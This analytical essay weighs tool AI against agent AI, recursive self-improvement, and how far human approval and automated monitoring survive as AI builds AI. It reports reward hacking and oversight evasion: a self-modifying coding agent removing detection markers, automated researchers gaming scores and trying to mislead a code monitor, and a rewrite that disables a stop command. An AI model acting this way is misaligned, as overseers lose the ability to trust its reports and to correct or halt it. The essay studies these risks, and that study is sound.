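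If the method scaled, it would complete the reduction. We could replace `predict` in Karnofsky's code with the recovered world model and get an advising tool with the agent's knowledge of its environment. Richens and colleagues mention safety proposals to build passive oracles instead of agents, and they describe these oracles as essentially world models.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns what information an agent contains, and extracting that information could take a lot of computation. The procedure has to repeat the door test for every combination of state, action and next state. There are 2,000 of these in the test world, and a world with a million states and five actions has five trillion. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) relaxes the competence condition, so that the agent only has to do well on average over the test goals. That helps with agents that do better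 on some goals than others, but the number of test goals still grows with the square of the number of states. Somebody would then have to plan with the extracted model, which can take far more computation than running the agent.

Some of the theorem's assumptions fail in the cases that matter here. It assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so it doesn't strictly apply to a world in which patients can die or a dictator can win for good. Its assumption that the agent sees everything is less of a problem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and agents that choose at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half. Cifuentes also shows that for agents that don't randomise, goals with just two alternatives are enough.

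Cifuentes points out that, oddly, an agent in the extension can achieve a goal without knowing it has, because the goals refer to the true state of the world. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the result no longer holds. An agent that can't tell any two states apart can then be optimal while knowing nothing about the world behind its observations. This seems to me a serious limitation for real systems, since developers usually have to reward what they can measure.

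Another weakness is that an agent's competence tends to be uneven. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any fixed bound on failure, an imperfect agent that decides from the current state alone will exceed it on some sufficiently deep goals. The paper recommends certifying the agent's knowledge one transition at a time, because a long task often depends on a few crucial steps, such as logging in to a website. For a certified transition, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ when $\delta$ is small. However, the algorithm checks the agent against the true probability, which it takes as an input, so it audits knowledge for which we already have a reference. A tool built from the certified pieces would be reliable only where the agent was.

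The theorem also allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. The error bound can be small and still exceed a rare event's probability, so the recovered model may treat a one-in-a-thousand outcome as impossible. An agent can do well on most goals without knowing about such outcomes, but they include the side effects that a user of an advising tool would most want to see before approving a plan. Even less can be recovered from an agent that considers only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that is perfect at one-step goals place no limits on the probabilities, because it can pick the best action without knowing how likely that action is to work.

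I think the largest gap in the commenter's argument is that the theorem's "agent" is a system that accepts any goal we give it, which this report calls an executing tool. We also have to give it thousands of goals. An agent AI with one final goal of its own might not cooperate with requests to nod or wave, and its behaviour would reveal only what matters for that goal. The commenter's "corresponding tool" is the agent with its own goal taken out so that we can supply another. If training has mixed the goal in with everything else the system learned, it may not be possible to take it out.

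### Whether acting makes a system more able

Even if we could convert any agent into a tool, the best tools might be less capable than the best agents unless someone built the agents first. Gwern argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, as well as more useful, because it can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute, and which experiments to run. If so, an advising tool as capable as the best agent might be impossible to make without making an agent along the way, or impossible to make at all. Gwern also argues that competition will favour systems that don't wait for people.

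Choosing data can greatly reduce the amount needed. Suppose we know that a compound breaks down somewhere within a 1,000-degree range, and we want to find the temperature to within one degree. We need about 1,000 tests if we fix them all in advance, but only 10 if we choose each one after seeing the last result, because each test can then halve the range. Gwern cites similar theoretical results, in which the number of examples needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ falls from the order of $1/\varepsilon$ to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

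One of Gwern's main examples is AlphaGo, the Go program. It began by learning to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in those games. Another example is adaptive computation, in which a neural network decides how long to work on a problem before answering, so that it spends more effort on the hard parts.

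Most of Gwern's examples date from 2016 to 2019, but these two have held up well. In 2025 and 2026, developers of the leading language models usually train a model first to predict text that people wrote, and then to solve problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a program can score its attempts. AlphaGo similarly progressed from imitation to practice, though few real problems can be scored as clearly and easily as a game of Go. The language models also write out long chains of reasoning and tend to write longer ones for harder questions, which is another form of adaptive computation.

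However, models trained only to predict have become more capable than the argument suggests. Gwern later remarked on how well GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. Its training data described many people's actions and their results, so it could learn from their experiments without running its own.

The examples are also mostly about acting in training. A Go program that learned by playing itself can afterwards just suggest moves to a human, and it plays no worse when the human places the stones. Kenton and colleagues argued that the training process can be an agent even when the finished system isn't. Deciding how long to think before answering is a choice, but it changes nothing outside the computer, and Karnofsky's definition of a tool allows it. The examples show that a highly capable advising tool probably needs to have acted during training. That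 matters for safety, because somebody has to run the training, but it doesn't show that the finished tool must act.

Some practice can take place in a simulator instead of the real world. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model built to simulate the environments that software agents work in. One of its two designs keeps the simulator separate from the agent, much as Karnofsky separated predicting from acting, while the other combines them in a single system. But the value of this practice depends on how accurate the simulator is, and an unfamiliar area of medicine may still require trying things in the real world.

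The objection is strongest where the answer depends on information that nobody has yet. An advising tool can still choose its experiments, as long as a person runs them. For ten temperature tests, this adds little delay. But Gwern also describes a robot arm learning to grip, which has to try a movement, learn from the result and try a better one until it succeeds. If that takes 100,000 attempts, a person who approves each one is by far the slowest part of the process. The advising tool could in principle learn the same skill, but it might take too long to be useful.

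### Ability, behaviour and harm

The reductions therefore support a qualified version of the commenter's premise for advising tools. A short program can turn a sufficiently general planner into an agent, and a sufficiently general agent contains much of what an advising tool would need. The losses in conversion are mostly time, computation and knowledge of rare events.

So far we have discussed only what a system can do, which is a poor guide to what it will do. A laptop can send a million fraudulent emails, but only if somebody installs the right program. Karnofsky's code with the wrapper loop will send packets until someone stops it, while the same code without the loop will display a plan and finish. Both versions use the same planner, but only the one without the loop needs a person to decide whether to carry out the plan. To predict what a tool will do, we need to know who controls it,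 what they ask for, whether they add the loop, and whether training has left the tool with a goal that nobody asked for.

A tool can match an agent's abilities under a reduction and still be less dangerous, partly because the reduction ignores delay. Suppose an agent can design and release a dangerous virus in an hour, and a tool can guide its user to the same result in six months. Under the reduction, they have the same ability. But the tool's user has to spend those months ordering supplies, hiring people and running experiments, any of which could give the plan away.

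## Self-modification at a user's request

The can-opener commenter's argument depends on one ability in particular, because its third line gives a tool AI whatever power of self-modification an agent AI has. But people could ask a tool to modify itself in very different ways. Suppose a hospital has a tool that plans treatments, and the staff want better plans. They could use any of these arrangements:

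- *Advised change*: the tool reports how it would alter its own program, and engineers decide whether to install the alteration.
- *Bounded improvement run*: the tool modifies itself ten times, or until it scores 95% on a set of test cases, and then stops. The staff get back a new tool.
- *Standing order*: the tool keeps improving itself from now on.

An advising tool can't carry out a bounded run or a standing order unless somebody adds a program that installs the changes. Only the standing order resembles self-modification "without limit", so an argument against unlimited self-modification doesn't automatically apply to a hospital that updates its tool once a year.

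### Karnofsky's bounded run

Karnofsky proposed the bounded run in reply to people who thought that AGI would almost certainly come from an AI rewriting its own source code, and that this process would inevitably produce an agent. He rejected both claims. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage in which he suggests plugging a tool into a self-improvement process that ends after a set number of rounds or at a set "intelligence threshold". He thought the process could be quite powerful and still produce a tool. This is plausible because rewriting a program to make better predictions doesn't in itself add an instruction to act on them.

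He had sketched such a loop a year earlier, in his emails with Tallinn, while imagining what he would do with a powerful tool if he were greedy and unethical. He would try to take over the world immediately, and would modify the tool only if it wasn't yet good enough. In simplified form, his loop was:

```
repeat:
    modify predict
    plan = best action for taking over the world
    if plan is fast enough and confidence is high enough:
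        report(plan)
        stop
```

Karnofsky added that even if he were a villain, the last thing he would want is to let the AI modify itself beyond recognition and act on its own. A user who wants to conquer the world has a selfish reason not to give the AI a standing order to do this, since an AI that stops obeying is useless to that user.

The loop changes only the prediction function. It does not change the code that interprets the user's request and reports the plan. This design guarantees that the tool stays obedient only if the program has separate parts for these tasks. A neural network may use the same weights to interpret the request, make predictions and compose the report, so a change intended to improve one can affect the others.

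The stopping rule also has a weakness, because its estimates of speed and confidence both come from `predict`, which the loop has just rewritten. A change that made the predictions overconfident could end the loop early with a bad plan, and one that made them too cautious might keep it running forever. A fixed number of rounds avoids this problem, as does a test that somebody else writes and scores, if the tool can't access the answers.

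### Tallinn's three cases

Tallinn doubted that a powerful tool would remain just a tool. In May 2011 he divided the possibilities into three cases, which appear in the emails of Karnofsky and Tallinn:

| Can the oracle work out how to improve itself? | Does it make the changes? | Tallinn's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | It isn't really more powerful than its creators, so there is no sudden takeoff |
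| Yes, better than its developers can | Yes | It keeps gaining power, as in the classic story of runaway AI |
| Yes | No, because it lacks the drive or something prevents it | The situation is unstable, because anyone can add a wrapper loop that installs the improvements |

Tallinn thought runaway improvement was more likely than restraint, because the easiest way to build a superintelligent program is to use its early versions to develop the later ones. He compared this to how programmers use a compiler, which translates code into a form computers can run, to compile the compiler's own code.

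Karnofsky questioned whether a very powerful AI would necessarily be able to improve itself. He could easily imagine an AI that could cure every disease but couldn't find a change to its own algorithm that it *knew* would improve its predictions in every domain. He said the human way of predicting had evolved through millions of years of trial and error, which an AI couldn't quickly repeat. Tallinn replied that evolution had worked with very unsuitable materials and had selected for the survival of genes, not for clear thinking. He expected the first AGI to find plenty of easy improvements.

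By late June, Karnofsky conceded that an AGI might be able to improve itself. His case then rested mainly on a bet about what developers would choose to do. They would either ask the AI to suggest improvements and consider them, as a driver considers a route on Google Maps, or build specialised programs to improve particular parts of the process. Tallinn thought this required too many things to go right. The first AGI would have to be an advising tool and have no side effects, and nobody could use it to create another kind of AGI. He put the chance of all three below 10%.

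The table omits trial and error. An AI that can't predict what a change will do can still copy itself, change the copy and measure the result, so poor foresight offers less protection than Tallinn's first case suggests. Trial and error also requires somebody to build and run each candidate before anyone knows how it behaves.

### Improvement without a self

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that AI could improve very quickly without any system transforming itself. AI research consists of many different tasks, such as developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network architectures and designing chips, and none of these requires an AI that is good at everything. If separate systems automate these tasks, and each round of research produces better systems for the next, progress can accelerate while every system in use remains a fixed piece of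 software. AI research could produce self-transforming agents, but it doesn't need to use them.

Drexler also thinks central development is better engineering than self-modification. Suppose a million people use a translation program. If every copy rewrote itself after its own conversations, each would learn only from its own user. A central development service can pool the data from all the copies, train one upgrade, test it and release it. He adds that the ability to build better AI would appear before the broader abilities needed to seize control of the world, so developers could first apply that ability to ordinary research.

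Laboratories' current use of AI is closer to Drexler's account than to a program editing itself. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the most advanced models now help develop their successors. In this process, a model helps people build a new model without being changed itself.

Drexler's account supports the commenter's claim that rapid improvement doesn't require an agent, and he sees no obvious limit to how fast that improvement could go. But it also implies that a user can get a much better tool without giving any machine a standing order to rewrite itself. Drexler still expects somebody to build unsafe agents unless others actively prevent it, and he sees "no bright line" between those agents and safe services.

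His account also doesn't show whether a successor will be obedient. If one set of tools designs the next, the set as a whole is modifying itself even though no single tool is, and an error in one generation can still affect the next.

### What has to survive each change

The hospital wants a successor that plans better but also takes the hospital's orders, reports honestly and stops when told to. Each change to a tool has to preserve this obedience, whereas each change to an agent has to preserve the agent's final goal.

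An agent often has a reason to protect its goal, as Steve Omohundro argued in 2008. For example, an agent whose only goal is to preserve a forest would reject a rewrite that made it much faster but indifferent to trees. It can predict that its faster successor would let the forest burn, which is a bad outcome by its present goal.

Omohundro's argument applies only to an agent that foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves results about two kinds of agent that don't do this. A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have at the time. If it can, it will replace its goal with one that gives the highest possible score to everything that might happen. An *ignorant* agent leaves the effects of self-modification out of its calculations. Changing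 itself makes no difference to the value it computes, so it may or may not do so.

A tool that looks for ways to improve itself can easily resemble the ignorant agent. Suppose the hospital's tool ranks rewrites of itself by how accurately they predict patients' recovery. Two of them would raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, but one would also introduce a fault that makes the program ignore the stop command. The ranking considers only accuracy, so the two rewrites tie, even though the tool isn't trying to escape anyone's control.

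The hospital can add obedience to the score, but then somebody has to work out how to define and measure it. A program might stop on command in every test and still ignore the command during an unusual operation.

Foresight could make an executing tool less obedient. Suppose the hospital orders it to cure a disease and lets it improve itself. A successor that keeps working whatever anyone says is more likely to find the cure than one that stops when the hospital changes its mind. Under Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals, the tool would then have a reason to protect its current order rather than its obedience. A tool needn't reason like this, but its user can't rely on that argument to keep it obedient.

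### Proving that a successor is trustworthy

Ideally, a system would make a change only after proving that the change was an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber described such a system in *Gödel Machines*, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own software, what is known about its environment, and a utility function.
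2. A *proof searcher* systematically generates pairs, each consisting of a program and a possible proof.
3. When it finds a valid proof that a program would rewrite the software in a useful way, the machine runs that program.

The rewrite can alter any part of the software. Schmidhuber's survey *2006* (2007) says that even a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher can be the best option according to the utility function. The machine must prove that making the change now is better than continuing to search for an alternative, so it can't accept a small improvement that rules out a larger one it could expect to find.

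The survey also says that a user can define the utility function. A Gödel machine could therefore be an executing tool that improves itself only in ways that provably serve its user's stated goal. But a proof is only as reliable as its axioms. Nobody knows how to write axioms from which we could derive how a new treatment planner will affect actual patients, and the machine doesn't change itself without a proof.

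The proof also concerns only the utility function. If the hospital's function counts cured patients and doesn't mention the stop command, a rewrite that disables the command could be provably useful because it would prevent interruptions.

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff identified another difficulty, which they called the *Löbian obstacle*. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, it arises when a system that builds successors similar to itself tries to verify that they will keep similar goals. If the system and its successors reason from the same axioms, the system could trust them by proving that whatever they conclude will be true.

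Suppose the original system, A, acts only when it can prove in a formal theory $T$ that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor, B, that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. A can't foresee every proof that B will find. It therefore has to show in general that if B proves an action safe, the action really is safe. But a theorem of the logician Martin Löb puts a severe limit on what a theory can establish about its own proofs:

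$$\text{if } T\vdash(\Box_T\varphi\rightarrow\varphi),\ \text{ then } T\vdash\varphi$$

Here $\varphi$ is any statement, $\vdash$ means "proves", and $\Box_T\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is provable in $T$. By the theorem, $T$ can prove "if $\varphi$ is provable in $T$, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can already prove $\varphi$. If $T$ could prove this for every statement, it could prove it for $0=1$, and would therefore prove $0=1$. So a consistent theory can't give A the general trust in B that A needs.

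A can get around the obstacle by giving B a weaker theory, which A's own theory can prove reliable. B must then give its successor an even weaker theory. If A starts 100 levels up, it can begin a chain of 100 successors, but the last one has no weaker theory to pass on. In principle, this could be enough for a bounded improvement run, because the user sets the number of rounds in advance, but no finite number of levels is enough for a standing order. Even in the bounded run, each successor has a weaker logic than its predecessor, which is a strange drawback for an improvement.

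The Löbian obstacle concerns certainty about a successor whose reasoning we can't predict. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular simple program is safe, or engineers from testing a successor and accepting some risk. But the risk accumulates with each change, so a level that is acceptable for one change may not be acceptable for a hundred.

### How small risks accumulate

Suppose each change to a tool has a 99% chance of preserving its obedience, independently of the other changes. The probability that obedience survives all $n$ changes is then $0.99^n$. If a check catches and reverses nine in ten failures, the risk per change falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the probability rises to $0.999^n$.

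| Number of changes | Obedience survives without a check | Obedience survives with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

Independence is a strong assumption. It means that the success of earlier changes doesn't affect the chance that the next one goes wrong. If the 1% instead represents our doubt about whether the whole method works, and a method that works once always works, then the AI has a 99% chance of still being obedient after 100 changes.

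The risk could also grow with each change, as the successors become harder to understand. If it starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points each time, it reaches 10% at the hundredth change, and the chance that the AI is still obedient after all 100 is only about 0.5%.

The calculation assumes that the check works equally well throughout. A tool may become better at passing the check without becoming more obedient, particularly if its developers keep whichever version scores highest. If the tool also carries out the check, a change that makes it less obedient might also weaken the check.

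If a user gives a tool a standing order to modify itself, any fixed risk that a change ends its obedience is too high, because the probability that obedience survives approaches zero as the changes continue. Obedience has a chance of lasting forever only if the risk per change falls quickly enough. For example, if the risk starts at 1% and halves with every change, obedience has a 98% chance of surviving an endless series of changes. Someone would have to show that the checks improve quickly enough, even as the tool becomes more capable.

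### Experiments on self-modifying systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine, introduced in 2025, replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. It is a coding agent that edits its own code but not its underlying language model. The system keeps an archive of versions and scores new ones on programming problems. Later versions did much better on these problems. But when the researchers tried to use the system to reduce false claims of having run software tools, one version instead raised its score by removing the markers they used to detect such claims.

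In other experiments, safety sometimes declined even though no one rewarded the decline. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined agents that improve by training on their own output, storing memories, making tools or revising their workflows. Safety got worse in some agents of each kind. For example, a coding agent refused fewer harmful requests after it had stored memories of earlier tasks.

*Subliminal Learning* (2025) suggests one reason a decline might be hard to notice. The researchers gave a language model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, if both had started from the same base model. A successor trained on its predecessor's output might therefore inherit traits that nobody can find by reading the training data. In principle, it could inherit good traits this way too.

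AI systems can also repair such faults. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) report that an automated agent reduced problems such as sycophancy and political bias in language models with minimal human intervention. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide more extensive evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers and had them work on ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, power seeking and obeying instructions hidden in data.

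Five automated researchers worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, got a separate monitor to approve the code, trained the target model for about 30 minutes and sent it for scoring. The score was based on how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour the method closed, combined across three to five benchmarks. The evaluators rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

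The best methods closed 82% of the gap for deception, 41% for power seeking and 26% for sycophancy. On all ten problems, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the automated researchers never saw, and the gains carried over to larger models. Improvements didn't generalise when the automated researchers worked on only one benchmark.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people submitted ideas. The comparison favours the automated researchers because they could revise their methods after seeing results and the people couldn't. Each winning automated method was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead may be due to luck.

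One trial came closer to a model improving its own successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It could create training data but couldn't invent new training methods. Its best attempt closed 65% of the gap using only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the experimenters measured the result with the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve scores on, so the 65% may be too high.

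These results suggest that a tool's successor needn't be less trustworthy than the tool itself, at least if people can measure what they care about. But Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a tool that keeps improving would undergo. They note that fixing one problem can make another worse, and that nobody can train against a failure that no benchmark detects.

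A second monitor confirmed that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the researcher resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others it imitated the benchmark's format or tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. None of the cheating attempts became a winning method, but Chen and colleagues say that their researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection. They warn that a system that optimized harder for its score could manipulate the evaluations. They also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability if the remaining failures show up only in work that lasts for days, because each experiment would then take much longer.

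### Whether improvement can be unlimited

"Unlimited" self-improvement might mean that improvement never stops, that it keeps accelerating, or that it becomes infinite in a finite time. The difference is easiest to see in a simple model where $A$, the quality of a system's algorithms, starts at 1 and improves at speed $\dot A = A^e$.

- If $e=0.5$, then $A$ reaches 36 after 10 units of time and about 2,600 after 100. It never stops growing, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.
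- If $e=1$, growth is exponential, and $A$ reaches about 22,000 after 10 units.
- If $e=2$, then $A$ becomes infinite after 1 unit.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would speed up by itself, with no increase in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. In their basic model, better algorithms affect research in two ways. They make the next discovery easier or harder to find, and they also make AI systems more capable, which then helps with the research. Acceleration requires

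$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

where $C$ is AI capability. Each $\varepsilon$ is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in the first quantity that follows from a 1% increase in the second. Suppose that $\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}$ is 0.5, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is 0.4 and $\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}$ is 0.8. The total is 0.82, so the percentage growth rate falls. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and $\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}$ rises to 1.5, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that an AI can help improve AI without causing an explosion.

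Cunningham and colleagues base their own estimate on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Acceleration would require each additional point on the index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual increase has been around 9% per point since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, that would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about 4 times at 15% per point.

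The estimate is far from certain. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper also finds plenty of evidence that the 9% has been rising.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 also suggested that people were still necessary. It reported that the model was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers" and didn't cross the company's threshold for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of research. Anthropic has an interest in how its own product is judged, but its assessment agrees with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues. The company doesn't regard the limit as permanent. Its *When AI builds itself* warns that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing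 control.

Several bottlenecks could slow improvement even if the threshold is crossed. Cunningham and colleagues consider computing power for experiments, training and running the AI researchers, as well as high-quality data and the parts of research that still need people. A system might also become excellent at improving benchmark scores without getting much better at anything else. The dictator's tool, for example, might become very good at making its own training cheaper but remain poor at extending her life.

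Some of these shortages depend on what the tool is allowed to do. An advising tool can recommend buying another data centre, but somebody else has to pay for and build it. An executing tool with access to its user's money could order the equipment itself and earn money to buy more. How far it could improve under a standing order would then depend partly on how much its user let it spend.

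## How much human direction remains when AI systems improve AI systems

People can direct an AI's self-improvement closely or hardly at all. A hospital that gives its tool a standing order to keep improving has directed it once. If engineers also read and approve every change, they direct it hundreds of times. Human direction has four parts, and people can keep some of them while giving up the others:

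- *Setting the goal*: the staff ask for better treatment plans.
- *Approving steps*: an engineer has to agree to each change before the tool makes it.
- *Checking results*: somebody tests the successor before any patient depends on it.
- *Stopping*: somebody can halt the process, and it stays halted.

The can-opener commenter's argument depends only on who sets the goal. The dictator's machine counts as a tool because conquering the world was her idea. It would still count as one even if she never approved a step or checked a result, and had no way to switch it off.

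Karnofsky expected safety to come from three other features of an advising tool: a person has to carry out its plans, this leaves time to check them first, and the tool stops by itself after each answer. A tool that has lost all three differs from an agent only in where its goal came from, so it matters how many of them people keep once AI does most of the work.

### What approval costs

Approval is usually the most expensive part, because somebody has to do it at every step. Suppose an AI needs 10,000 steps to write, train and test a successor, and each step takes one second. Left alone, it finishes in under three hours. If an engineer spends 30 seconds approving each step, the job takes about 86 hours, which is nearly eleven working days of doing nothing else. Some other arrangements are cheaper:

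| Arrangement | Human time | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody approves anything | None | 2.8 hours |
| An engineer approves every step, at 30 seconds each | 83 hours | 86 hours |
| An engineer approves batches of 100 steps, at 5 minutes each | 8.3 hours | 11 hours |
| A monitoring program flags 1% of steps, and an engineer approves those at 30 seconds each | 50 minutes | 3.6 hours |

The savings come from less careful review. An engineer who approves steps in batches has three seconds for each one. With the monitoring program, 99% of the steps go ahead without a person seeing them, so safety depends mostly on what the program misses.

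A faster AI doesn't help much if a person still approves every step. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a process:

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/k}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the total time that the part takes, and $k$ is how many times faster it becomes. The AI's own work takes 1/31 of the 86 hours, so even an infinitely fast AI would make the whole job only about 3% faster. If no approval were needed, an AI ten times as fast would finish in 17 minutes. Requiring approval would then make the job about 300 times as long, compared with 31 times for the slower AI.

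Human approval causes much less delay when the steps are few and long. If each successor takes two weeks to train and engineers spend a day deciding whether to approve it, they add about 7% to the time. A laboratory might therefore be able to require human approval for every successor, though not for every edit to its code.

### Why competition favours less approval

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern uses Amdahl's law to argue that human oversight can put a firm at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading firm's decisions. Improving the algorithm can then at most double the firm's trading speed, while a rival without an overseer has no such limit. Gwern therefore finds it unsurprising that people struggle to intervene when trading software goes wrong. In 2012, for example, faulty software at Knight Capital lost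 the firm more than $400 million in under an hour.

The person in the loop may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the programs suggested moves and the humans chose among them. Gwern writes that by about 2007, players were increasingly losing through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. People who mostly approve a machine's choices can also lose the skill they need to judge them, as drivers do when they always follow GPS directions. A company could therefore keep an expensive approval step that catches almost no errors.

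Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. The argument is most convincing where speed brings in money and the firm can survive its mistakes. A hospital has more reason to keep a surgeon in charge, because a patient's death has serious consequences for the hospital. But when other people would bear most of the harm, a firm has too little reason to keep its checks, and competition makes this worse.

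By 2012, some people had made a version of this argument to Karnofsky, saying that humans would build agents to gain power quickly and outrace other teams. He replied, in a passage reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of "shortsighted greed", and wouldn't slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness either. He concluded that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

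This is a good answer to the Singularity Institute, which wanted to develop the theory, but a weaker one to Gwern, because it treats the builders of unsafe agents as reckless people whom everyone else could restrain. Careful firms face the same pressure, and a firm can give up human approval gradually without making an obviously reckless decision. Karnofsky himself wanted people to drop checks, one domain at a time, once the AI's proposals had proved reliable. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a firm dropped a check because it was unnecessary or because it was slow.

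### What the laboratories report

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works alone. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explain the top three levels:

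- At AL3, "collaborates", the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, "leads", it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.
- At AL5, it finds a problem, works out what to do about it, then develops, tests and deploys a solution with no human involved.

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5, so people at Anthropic still take some part in all the work the index covers. For about a quarter of it, they mainly set the task and supervise. The standing order in the hospital example would be close to AL5, because the tool would find its own problems to solve after the first request.

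Anthropic's own models produced these ratings. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, says the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the ratings. If Claude tends to overrate or underrate its own role, the evaluator may well share that bias. The rise from 1% to 26% may also make the change look more sudden than it was, because a modest improvement could move many tasks from just below the AL4 threshold to just above it.

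Other programs have largely taken over approval from humans. In August about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring program examined every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second program reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human. Raj reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month. Approving a billion decisions in a month, at 30 seconds each, would take about 52,000 people working full time.

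This resembles the last row of the table above, except that far fewer cases reach a person. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely attempt dangerous actions, or that the monitor often misses them. To find out which, someone would have to plant dangerous actions among the ordinary ones and count how many the monitor caught.

People keep more control over what the agents work on than over how the agents do it. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while the agent made most of those about how to do it.

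OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. In September the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research, including jobs that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Staff still choose what to research and which results to follow up, and they decide when to scale, pause and release systems. By mid-August the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, but very little of the text they produced was high-level planning.

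The agents also needed help with the tasks they were given. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. People were therefore contributing to the work as well as watching over it, but it's unclear how many of these tasks would have failed without them, because some interventions may have been minor or unnecessary.

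### Human attention as the bottleneck

According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents in an internal Anthropic study from October 2026 spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. By Amdahl's law, an agent that never had to wait could finish the same session up to five times as fast. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a person who keeps one agent waiting may be busy with another. The share of sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

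Checking takes time too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code, and that the company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. A Russian account of the October study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), adds that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week. Few people would do that for long, so reviewers are more likely to read a sample or rely on automated tests, and some will have another AI read the rest.

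So far, AI has sped up research while people remained involved. METR had access to internal data and staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026, and estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and reported that researchers used the models mainly as assistants. METR saw some signs that "fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", a warning quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

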